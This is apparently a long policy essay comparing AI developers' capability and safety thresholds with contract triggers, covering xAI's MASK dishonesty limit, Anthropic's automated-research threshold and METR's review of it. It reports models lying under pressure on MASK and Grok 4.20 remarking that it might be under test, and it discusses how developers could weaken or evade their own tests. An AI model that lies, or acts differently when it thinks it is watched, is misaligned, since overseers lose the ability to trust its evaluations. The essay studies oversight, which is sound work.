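Huntsman's half-year earnings fell 19.9%. Under a 20% trigger, whether Hexion had to buy the company would have depended on a tenth of a percentage point, and both sides' accountants would have fought over it. AI developers have at least as much room for manipulation as a company being sold, because they build the model and usually run the test too. But a dispute over a capability threshold usually can't go before a judge who has everyone's emails, as a merger dispute can.

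### Computing power as a legal threshold

Legislators have mostly based triggers on the amount of computation used in training rather than on test scores. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, and SB 53 covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup>. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the EU's line. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check it if they know what chips the developer used and for how long.

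The basis risk of a training-compute threshold is large. Training methods improve, so a given ability needs less computing power each year. The threshold also leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer a question, which Google's Deep Think mode was designed to increase. Developers can also train a cheap model on an expensive model's reasoning. xAI (2025), the company that makes the Grok models, wrote in its Risk Management Framework that this can quickly reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power. Nor does the amount of computing power used in training show whether a model is good at hacking or at translation.

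The laws limit the damage by using the number only to determine which developers have to assess their models. Someone still has to judge how dangerous each model is. In the EU, the Commission can also include a model that falls below the number or exempt one that exceeds it.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI went further than its competitors and made a test score a condition of release. Its August 2025 framework set as the criterion for deployment "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

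MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model will lie under pressure. The tester gives the model a reason to say something false, asks it separately what it believes, and compares the answers. The *dishonesty rate* is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so dodging a question doesn't count as lying.

Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI did not mention the framework's limit and wrote only that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The Midas Project summarizes this justification as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, but xAI did not write that. The blog post *xAI's new safety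 framework is dreadful* noted that the company had not directly acknowledged breaking its framework.

The coding argument is weak. The limit applied to "system deployment", with no exemption for specialized models, and xAI conceded in the same model card that people could use this one for general chat. The Midas Project adds that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it works as an agent, as coding models do. The last section of xAI's framework offered a possible defense, saying that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark. But xAI didn't argue that this was true of Grok Code Fast 1, as that defense would have required.

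The next model, Grok 4 Fast, can reason before it answers or skip the reasoning to save time. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), its dishonesty rate is 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so it was under the limit in one mode and over it in the other. Adding a short instruction to be truthful reduced the rates to 21% and 54%. xAI wrote in one passage that the product included such an instruction and in another that it did not. A developer that wanted a lower score could add the instruction for the test and leave it out for customers.

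In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 in its Thinking mode and 46% without reasoning. The Midas Project mistakenly calls the 49% an honesty rate. That rate was worse than the older Grok 4's 43%, but still under the limit by one percentage point, or about ten questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the variation due to chance) is about 1.6 points, so a different set of equally good questions could easily have put Grok 4.1 over the limit.

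xAI (2025) kept the limit in the framework that it wrote in December to comply with SB 53, which made it something that California's Attorney General could enforce. It then changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27% on a "modified version" of MASK in April. It gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test interfered with the instructions to each copy. Customers could use that mode anyway.

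By June 30, xAI had removed the limit. In its new framework, xAI (2026) bases the final decision about a threshold on "an overall judgment" of all the evidence, much as OpenAI does. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 1.9% on MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The correction is reasonable, but xAI did not publish a score under the old grading, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall since 2025 came from greater honesty.

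### Why benchmark triggers age

A benchmark *saturates* when models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is more capable. This can happen fast. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 within three months of Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%, which left little room for further gains. Some hacking tests have already saturated. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% and Grok 4.6 scored 90.0%, although xAI called Grok 4.6 its most capable model. Models might never reach a 95% threshold on that test for reasons unrelated to safety, such as mistakes in the answer key.

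Published benchmark questions also spread across the internet and into training data, so a model can learn the answers without acquiring the ability being tested. A developer can cause a milder form of this problem without cheating. During training, xAI sensibly penalized Grok 4.20 for lying, but such training could improve behavior more on questions that resemble those in MASK than elsewhere.

Other tests trigger a commitment too soon. Grok 4.20 scored 54% on a multiple-choice test about troubleshooting virology experiments, while human experts scored 22%. If xAI had promised to stop at the expert level, it would have had to stop, even though answering such questions is much easier than growing a virus in a laboratory. xAI added filters for dangerous biology questions and released the model. A developer that has watched several models pass a test without obvious harm will be inclined to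 raise the threshold, and it may be right to do so.

Hurricanes are also easier to measure than AI models because their air pressure is the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. xAI warned in its 2025 frameworks that a model may behave differently if it can recognize a test, and in 9% of the company's alignment audits, Grok 4.20 remarked that it might be in one. It is also unclear whether MASK measures the right thing. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that it "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The same doubt applies to the $100 billion profit figure that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on as a test of AGI.

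### What a number leaves open

Nobody disputes that Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9%, but there were arguments about which models the limit covered, how xAI should run the test, and when it could make an exception. Jamaica's bond left less room for such arguments because the parties had fixed the terms in advance and an outside firm did the calculation, whereas xAI itself wrote the limit, ran the test, chose the instructions and revised the grading.

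xAI could easily have drafted a stricter clause. It could have promised to apply the limit to every model and mode it sold, to have an outside tester run a dated version of MASK with the same instructions that customers' models receive, and to announce any exception before seeing the score. Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast without reasoning would plainly have failed under that clause. For Grok 4.1, the clause would also have needed a margin for random variation in scores.

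Drafting cannot establish that a model becomes unsafe to release when its rate of lying rises from 49% to 51%. Someone has to choose the threshold and notice when it no longer tracks the danger. The EU's approach to computing power may work better for test scores than xAI's fixed limit. A score above the threshold would create a presumption that the model is dangerous, and the developer would have to persuade someone else that it is not.

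## Do parties deny a trigger that would cost them? Evidence from commercial contracts

xAI wrote its own limit on dishonesty, ran its own test and released a model that was over the limit. One company's conduct can't show whether parties usually deny a trigger that would cost them. If they usually read their triggers fairly, letting a developer decide is quick and cheap. If they don't, someone else has to decide.

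Buyers such as Tyson and Hexion claimed that a trigger had occurred because it would have released them from a deal. With a capability threshold, the developer is tempted to deny that the trigger has occurred. The closest commercial match is a contract in which one side controls events and has to pay if a milestone is reached.

Many *earn-outs* work this way. An earn-out is the part of a company's sale price that the buyer pays later, only if the business meets agreed targets. Buyers and sellers use one when they disagree about what the company is worth. After the sale, the buyer runs the business, so it decides how hard to work toward targets that would make it pay more. Sellers therefore often ask the buyer to promise a certain level of effort.

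### Johnson & Johnson's surgical robots

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion more if ten milestones were met. Eight depended on FDA clearances. J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach those eight. The contract defined this as the efforts J&J usually made for a "priority" medical device. J&J also promised not to let the cost of the milestone payments influence its decisions.

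J&J already had its own robot, Verb, which was behind schedule. Within weeks of buying Auris, it set Verb against Auris's newest robot, iPlatform, in a contest of seven test operations. Auris took more than 80 people off their normal work to get a months-old prototype ready. J&J preferred iPlatform, but then combined the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. Within a year, every engineer on iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left. J&J had shelved the robot by the end of 2021.

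In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, decided after a ten-day trial, the judge (Will, 2024) compared this with J&J's treatment of Velys, the only similar device that J&J could name as a priority. J&J had developed a simple first version of Velys, offered its staff cash for fast clearance, and never made the device compete to survive. The judge held that the contest alone broke J&J's promise.

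The evidence of motive came largely from J&J's own emails. In autumn 2019 the chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the two robots were worth less combined than apart. The finance chief said the estimate assumed J&J would pay every Auris milestone. Another executive told Gorsky that the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment", and Gorsky let the plan go ahead.

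J&J's explanation for the missed milestones also changed. In April 2020 it blamed a change in the FDA's approval process when it wrote down most of the milestones in its accounts, which produced a book profit of $983.6 million. J&J's staff started searching old files for design flaws in iPlatform only after the former shareholders sued. Will thought this looked like "tactical backfilling".

The judge did not find that J&J had broken its promise to put effort into Auris's other robot, Monarch. J&J had left one Monarch team about 15% short of staff, but she accepted that it had set its priorities sensibly. She did find fraud over one Monarch milestone, because J&J had called it almost certain without revealing that a patient had died in a related study. The damages, with interest, came to more than $1 billion.

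In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this but reversed one holding about iPlatform's first milestone (LeGrow, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*). The milestone required a particular type of FDA clearance, and the FDA had closed that route to new surgical robots. Will had held that the duty of good faith, which the law adds to every contract, obliged J&J to try the replacement route. The Supreme Court disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it. About $300 million of the award had depended on that holding, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues). The final judgment was for about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), a law firm that represented the sellers.

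J&J did not have to deny that any milestone had occurred. The FDA decided whether to clear a robot, but it could only consider one that J&J had finished and submitted. An outside judge gives limited protection if the party that would have to pay controls what the judge can consider.

### Alexion's abandoned drug

Alexion denied that a milestone had occurred. In 2018 it bought Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody for autoimmune diseases, for $400 million plus up to $800 million more if eight milestones were met. The first, worth $130 million, required a successful early trial in people, which the contract defined by five criteria. Alexion had promised to make the same efforts as a similar company would, so a court could compare its efforts with industry practice instead of its own past practice.

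Much of the project's drug supply was contaminated, the pandemic interrupted trials, and competitors moved ahead. Alexion still meant to continue when AstraZeneca, a larger drug company, bought it in July 2021 and promised $500 million in recurring savings. Within three weeks of the purchase, Alexion paused a trial that was due to treat its first patient the following week.

After a seven-day trial, Zurn (2024) found in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* that the early results Alexion received in September 2021 were typical of such drugs. Alexion began describing them as new and unexpected. An AstraZeneca expert and an outside expert both said the results raised no safety concerns. Alexion ended the project in December anyway, citing those results as the main reason.

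The judge ruled that the early trial had met all five criteria, two of which Alexion had disputed, and awarded the $130 million. She also ruled that ending the project broke Alexion's promise to put effort into it. In June 2025 the court set the damages for that breach at more than $180 million (Goodwin, *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach*, 2025). The court weighted the lost payments by how likely they had been (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Calculating Earnout Damages*, 2025). In August 2026 the parties were still asking the judge how to calculate interest (Zurn, letter in *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, 2026).

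Zurn inferred Alexion's motives partly from the order of events, since the pressure to save money came before the gloomy reading of the data. Cutting costs may have mattered more to Alexion than avoiding the milestones, and its managers may have sincerely believed their new interpretation. A test based only on whether the company was honest and rational, like the one Alfa passed, might not have caught such a reinterpretation. A developer under pressure to release a model could likewise persuade itself that a worrying score came from a flaw in the test, and Anthropic has given its own account of such pressure.

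### Venture Global's gas plant

Venture Global started producing liquefied natural gas at its Calcasieu Pass plant in Louisiana in 2022. It had long-term contracts to supply Shell, BP and others, but deliveries would begin only when the plant entered commercial operation. After Russia invaded Ukraine, market prices reached record highs. For more than three years, the company sold cargoes on the open market instead, saying it was still commissioning the plant (testing it and fixing faults before normal operation).

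Sellers have a legitimate reason to want a commissioning period. The law firm Bracewell (2025) explains that once commercial operation begins, sellers often have to pay for any gas they fail to deliver. Venture Global also pointed to faulty equipment and problems with the plant's power supply. But it was responsible for declaring commercial operation, and it earned more by waiting while market prices were high.

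The customers brought separate arbitrations, with these results so far:

- *Shell* lost in August 2025.

- *BP* won in October 2025. The tribunal found that Venture Global had not declared commercial operation in time and had not acted as a "Reasonable and Prudent Operator", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *bp wins arbitration dispute against Venture Global LNG*.

- *Repsol* lost in February 2026. An arbitrator found that Venture Global had acted as a "reasonable and prudent operator", as Oil & Gas Journal's *Venture Global gets arbitrator’s nod in Repsol dispute* (2026) reports.

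- *Galp* won in October 2026, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Tribunal Says Venture Global Stiffed Galp on Calcasieu Pass LNG* (2026).

Venture Global said that BP's award contradicted the findings in Shell's case (EnergyNow, 2025). This is hard to check because arbitration is usually private, and the public accounts give the results with little of the reasoning. One arbitration tribunal generally doesn't have to follow another, and the contracts or the evidence may have differed. But in the BP and Repsol cases, the arbitrators applied the same phrase to the same plant and reached opposite conclusions. "Reasonable and prudent" is vague enough that they may have set different thresholds for meeting it.

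If independent arbitrators can disagree like this, a single ruling against a company is weak evidence that it acted in bad faith. Venture Global's conduct over three years is more suggestive, because it kept choosing the interpretation that let it sell at market prices. But serious, lasting faults at the plant would also explain that conduct, and two of the four rulings favored the company.

Losing may also cost less than complying. Galp's damages are capped at $170 million, and the hearing to set them won't take place until 2027 or 2028. BP is seeking from $3.7 billion to over $6 billion, according to LNG Prime's *BP seeks more than $3.7 billion in damages from Venture Global*. A company that expects its damages to be small and late can profit from denying a trigger even if it thinks it will lose.

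### The prevention doctrine

A promise to pay on a condition would be worth little if the party that owed the money could freely prevent the condition. Under the *prevention doctrine*, a party that wrongfully prevents a condition cannot use its absence to avoid performing. Section 245 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* applies this rule when a party's breach contributes materially to the condition's failure. The court then excuses the condition, and the party must perform as if it had occurred.

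Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the doctrine in *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021). The private equity firm Kohlberg had agreed to buy DecoPac, which supplies cake decorations to supermarkets. The seller could force Kohlberg to complete the purchase only if lenders provided the loans. They didn't, but the court found that Kohlberg had not tried as hard as it had promised to get the loans, and ordered it to complete the purchase.

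The word "wrongfully" limits the doctrine. A buyer that has promised no particular effort and has kept the right to run the business as it likes can often let a milestone fail without breaching any duty. The party's conduct must also have contributed to the failure. In the J&J and Alexion cases, the sellers had express promises of effort to enforce, so they could win damages without the doctrine. Kamkar, in *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn-Outs*, notes that the J&J appeal and another 2026 decision, *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, dealt with buyers' interference through different legal mechanisms.

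### What the same conduct would look like in AI

The doctrine doesn't transfer directly to capability thresholds, because a developer can have good reasons to prevent a trigger. Auris's shareholders wanted J&J to reach the milestones, but the public would prefer that models never become able to cause a catastrophe. If a developer keeps dangerous biology out of a model's training data and the model stays below the threshold, nobody has reason to object. But the public does need the developer to find out what the model can do, so the equivalent of J&J's conduct would be to obstruct the process of determining whether the model has reached the threshold.

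- *Not testing.* It promises to assess a model before release, skips the assessment, and then says it has no evidence of a dangerous ability.

- *Testing weakly.* It tests a version that refuses harmful requests, or allows the model too little time or computing power, and treats the low score as proof of low ability.

- *Delaying the determination.* It has strong results but keeps calling them preliminary while it uses or sells the model, much as a gas company might keep calling a working plant unfinished.

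A missing test or a late decision doesn't prove any of this, because the test may have been broken or the staff may have needed more time to understand a strange result. In the earn-out cases, the judges could tell an excuse from a reason because they saw the companies' internal records from the time of the decisions. For a developer, the equivalent evidence would be internal messages showing why it postponed a test, whether a release date came up, and whether its explanation later changed.

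A developer could write the principle behind the doctrine into its own framework. If it had not finished the promised tests by a set date, it would treat the model as having reached the threshold until it finished them. Skipping a test would then no longer help it avoid the safeguards.

### How often parties do this

These cases show that large companies sometimes block or deny triggers that would cost them money, even when they have lawyers and enforceable contracts. How often this happens is unclear, because litigated cases are a biased sample. When a buyer pays a milestone on time, there is no court judgment. Other disputes end in private settlements. Offshore Engineer's *BP Wins $1B Arbitration Case Against Venture Global Over LNG Shipments* mentions one that Venture Global reached with a customer it did not name. Sellers may also miss a breach, because they rarely see the buyer's emails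 unless they sue.

Buyers sometimes win even the cases that reach judgment. In March 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that the drug company Astellas did not owe $115 million in milestone payments, according to Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026).

It is therefore unsafe to assume that a party will interpret its own trigger fairly, but there is no good basis for assuming that most parties cheat. AI developers have a reason for care that J&J's managers lacked, because their employees would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else. But unlike these buyers, a developer usually faces no counterparty with a contract, a large sum at stake and the right to demand its emails.

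Researchers could learn more by studying all earn-outs, including those that buyers paid without complaint. Before the purchase, J&J estimated an 85% chance of reaching iPlatform's first milestone and a 75% chance for the later ones. With enough estimates like these, researchers could check whether buyers reach milestones about as often as they expected. A shortfall might only mean that buyers are too optimistic before they buy, so researchers would also need to compare milestones the buyer controls with those it can't influence. If reported revenue fell just short of targets much more often than it just exceeded them, that would also suggest interference.

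For AI, the most direct check would be to give outside specialists a developer's complete test records and ask whether the trigger had been met, without telling them what the developer decided. If they disagreed with the developer about equally often in each direction, the likely cause would be vague wording, but if the developer's answer was nearly always the more convenient one, it would be bias. The specialists would also have to look for tests the developer had left out, since the records alone could make a weak set of tests look complete. Developers could start with retired models, where a leak would do less harm.

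## Do AI developers read thresholds in their own favour? Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. Few such decisions by an AI developer are as well documented. Anthropic published much of its evidence, the testing organization METR reviewed it, and the employee who led that month's rewrite of the policy described the pressure to find the threshold unmet. Outsiders can look for the kinds of signs that judges found in J&J's emails, though they have far less evidence than the judges did.

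### How Anthropic changed the threshold

AI that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that nobody could assess new models or protect against them in time. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, had two thresholds for this. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic then had to protect the model well against theft and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. A model reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, the growth of computing power, counting gains from better algorithms. Anthropic then needed security that could keep out state hackers.

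Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single one on February 24, 2026. The new threshold covers AI that could do all the work of large, first-rate research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. This is higher than the old lower threshold, because a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job, but not a senior one's, would have crossed the old one and might not cross the new one. The main duty at the lower threshold continues in a different form, since Anthropic now has to discuss the risk of sabotage by its models in every Risk Report.

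Anthropic reworked the details in April and again in July. Under version 3.4, the current one, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two things is true:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $4 billion would qualify, and models that did it for $6 billion would not.

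2. AI progress is going, or is expected to go, twice as fast as it would without much help from AI. It must also be twice as fast as the best pace Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two normal years bring a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

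To double the overall pace, automated research may have to more than double the pace of progress on algorithms. Suppose automated researchers improve the algorithms but can't make chips arrive any faster, so computing power still grows threefold in a year. To reach 81, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three years' progress at the normal rate (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

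### Which changes clarified the threshold and which moved it

The February change moved the threshold, since doing an entry-level job is different from doing the work of a whole research staff. Anthropic described the April change as mostly a clarification, but conceded that it included "some substantive changes" to match what the company had meant all along.

The July change is harder to classify. People had asked Anthropic whether the threshold would be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them, but the overall pace did not change. Suppose progress would have slowed to a 3-fold gain a year without AI, and AI tools kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the pace, because two years of 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain. Anthropic decided that this case does not count, because a steady pace may just continue, and the threshold is meant to mark the start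 of AI improving itself faster and faster.

The reason is coherent, and it settled a real question. But Anthropic's general description still includes AI that dramatically speeds up researchers' work, and a reader could reasonably have thought it covered this case. On that reading, the July change made the threshold harder to reach.

So both changes whose direction is clear reduced the number of situations in which Anthropic would have to say the threshold had been met. A company that was getting clearer about which dangers concerned it could have made the same changes, since a threshold that a harmless model can cross is a bad one. The direction is a reason to examine the changes closely, but two changes are too few to show that Anthropic habitually reads thresholds in its own favour.

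A smaller example comes from Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risk. In one trial, experts with access to a model write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count the critical failures out of 18. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. After more analysis and expert advice, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to be more helpful to set off the warning. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change made no difference to that model.

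### The February determination

Opus 4.6 came out while the old thresholds still applied. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that the model had not reached AI R&D-4. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it could easily rule the threshold out, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. On a set of small research tasks, it scored 0.613, just over the limit of 0.6. In another test, it sped up a piece of code 427-fold, well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of an expert's work. It used experimental supporting software, which more than doubled its usual result.

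These tests consist mostly of short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks, so passing them did not show that the model could replace a researcher. But once the model had scored near the maximum on most of them, Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that possibility, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

In the survey, 16 people judged whether better supporting software and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the five more optimistic respondents had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported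 that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would count as reaching the threshold, though it wrote that it would expect many, from most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 might not have been enough, so Anthropic could perhaps have reached the same conclusion without the follow-up, which turned a divided result into a unanimous one.

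The choice of participants may also have affected the result. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. Anthropic said that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people with less experience of a model find it harder to judge. The median participant said that Opus 4.6 made them 100% more productive, which was less than in the earlier surveys.

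Anthropic acknowledged that the case was close. It called its argument "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that it was in a "gray zone". AI R&D-4 would have required a written case about misaligned goals, and Anthropic prepared one anyway as a Sabotage Risk Report, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. The required security was already in place.

Deciding that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold therefore saved Anthropic little work. It may have saved some time, because the company published the sabotage report shortly after launching the model and might have had to finish the report first if it had decided otherwise. Since Anthropic had so little to gain, the decision is a weak test of whether it reads its thresholds in its own favour.

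Later in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applied the new threshold. The company reused the survey, stating that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", without mentioning the five original answers. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The higher threshold made this decision easier, because Anthropic had been unsure how far Opus 4.6 was from doing an entry-level job but considered it far from being able to do all the company's AI research.

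### What METR found

METR began its official review of this part of the Risk Report on March 6 and published it on May 8. In its summary, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. Relying on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

The strongest objection in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was that the lowest answer people could choose, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. An employee who saw a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have had to give the same answer as one who saw a 45% chance. Even if all 16 had chosen it immediately, their average estimate could have been 40%, which is too high to call very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than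 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

METR also found that one of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a no, and told METR that the person had clearly been answering a different question. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that one participant hadn't answered directly and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published a second version of its review without this criticism.

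Other problems were smaller:

- Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

- Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.

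- The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, and Anthropic left that word out of its report. This made the result sound slightly stronger, because a model that modest improvements can't turn into a researcher might become one with major improvements.

All of these, and the miscounted answer, favored the conclusion that the model had not reached the threshold. The one-sided follow-up is the clearest case. If some of the eleven people who said "unlikely" had also misread the question, nobody would have found out, so corrections could only lower the number of positive answers. Staff acting in good faith who expected a no would naturally look into the surprising answers and accept the others. But a self-interested company would do the same, and the published record doesn't show which happened.

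METR criticized the reasoning as well as the survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but its threshold also covered dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress might speed up enormously without full automation. Anthropic did report that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year, but it had little confidence in that estimate. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields.

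METR accepted the conclusion largely because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the model had been on public sale for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from public use when it made its decision. That evidence suggests that Anthropic was right and that the people who first answered "likely" overestimated the model, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds in February.

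The review was less independent than an audit should be. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not do so or remove anything. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. In future, METR wants companies to be able to remove sensitive details but not block a review. The review was also partly out of date when it appeared, because it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

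### An insider's account of the pressure

On the day Anthropic adopted version 3.0, Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had seen the old policy create "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He had seen similar pressure to declare that safeguards would be strong enough in time. He added, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls", but wished the company were not in that position.

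He was writing about AI R&D-5 and a threshold for advanced weapons, not about AI R&D-4. He saw no realistic way to build the required safeguards in time, so the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally if a model had reached either threshold. He thought this would have damaged the company severely and done the public little good. His account therefore doesn't show that anyone felt such pressure over the survey.

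Both halves of Karnofsky's statement deserve some skepticism. He was defending the decision to drop the pause promise, and gave the pressure as one reason for it. He also works for Anthropic and advised on how it carried out the policy, so he was partly judging his own work when he wrote that it had made no unreasonable calls. Still, employees rarely volunteer that their company has a strong motive to get its safety findings wrong. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive and note that it could mislead outsiders about the risk.

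When a threshold is vague, a convenient answer can also be reasonable. Karnofsky could therefore be right that no single decision was indefensible, even if the pressure had affected several of them.

He expects the new policy to make honesty easier, because a Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk and no longer has to show that the company has met a standard. This is plausible. If the old penalties were distorting Anthropic's judgment, the company should now be readier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, because less depends on the answer. This prediction would be easier to check if Anthropic had not changed the threshold at the same time.

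### When Anthropic has to bring in a reviewer

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic itself decides which models get that label. A model qualifies by crossing the threshold for automated research, so narrowing the threshold also narrows the duty to seek a review and the promises about competitors that depend on the same label.

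A report counts as heavily redacted if its public version leaves out information a reasonable outside safety researcher would think important, so that someone who read only that version couldn't properly judge Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. Employees who see the complete text can object if they think it does.

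The Trust therefore has a say over the redactions but not over whether a model has crossed the threshold, although since April it has been able to request a review for any reason. Without such a request, redactions can make a review compulsory only if Anthropic judges that the model has crossed the threshold, so its judgement of a borderline model can determine whether a review is required. METR's review of the February report would have been voluntary under these rules, because Anthropic had judged that the threshold had not been crossed.

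The rules are otherwise stricter than the arrangement with METR, because they give Anthropic no general veto and call for comments within 30 days, whereas METR took seven weeks to deliver its final text.

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out in August 2026 and again covered automated AI research. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for an outside review of it and should do so next time. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but didn't change its conclusions. If no review was required in August either, Anthropic must have concluded that none of the models in the report had crossed the threshold, or that the redactions weren't significant.

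Anthropic's decision on November 30 to pause the general release of new advanced models is evidence that it doesn't always choose the convenient answer. But a company can be cautious about releases and still interpret a particular threshold in its own favour.

### What would settle the question

METR knew Anthropic's decision and had read its argument before forming its own view, so its review was not a blind check. A blind check would work better with several outside teams than with one. Before releasing a model, Anthropic would give each team the test results, the individual survey answers and the wording of the threshold. Each team would then record a probability that the model had crossed the threshold before seeing Anthropic's answer.

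The amount of disagreement among the teams would measure how vague the wording was. If the teams mostly agreed and Anthropic reached a different answer that suited it, vagueness would be a poor explanation for the difference. The teams should include people with different views of AI risk, since safety organizations may lean toward saying the threshold has been met.

One model would not be enough to show bias. If Anthropic were unbiased, each disagreement would be about equally likely to go either way, so five in a row would go in its favour by chance about once in 32 times. Anthropic publishes two to four Risk Reports a year, each covering four kinds of risk, and most of the determinations in them will probably be too clear to cause a disagreement, so collecting five disagreements could take years at one company. Including several developers would be quicker. METR's *Frontier Risk Report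 (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests that this is possible, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

Anthropic could test its survey much sooner. It could randomly give half the participants the original wording and half a neutral version, then compare the answers. It could also follow up with a random sample of participants, regardless of their answers, and decide in advance what result would count as reaching the threshold. If participants gave percentages, Anthropic could check those forecasts three months later.

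The second way of meeting the threshold depends partly on a quantity that outsiders could follow. METR recommended that Anthropic track and report how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much it spends on AI research. If Anthropic published its estimate of each year's gain and the method behind it, other researchers could check whether the figure was closer to 9 or to 81. They would still have to judge how much of any increase was due to automation.

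## Who bears the burden of proof when the tests are unclear? OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

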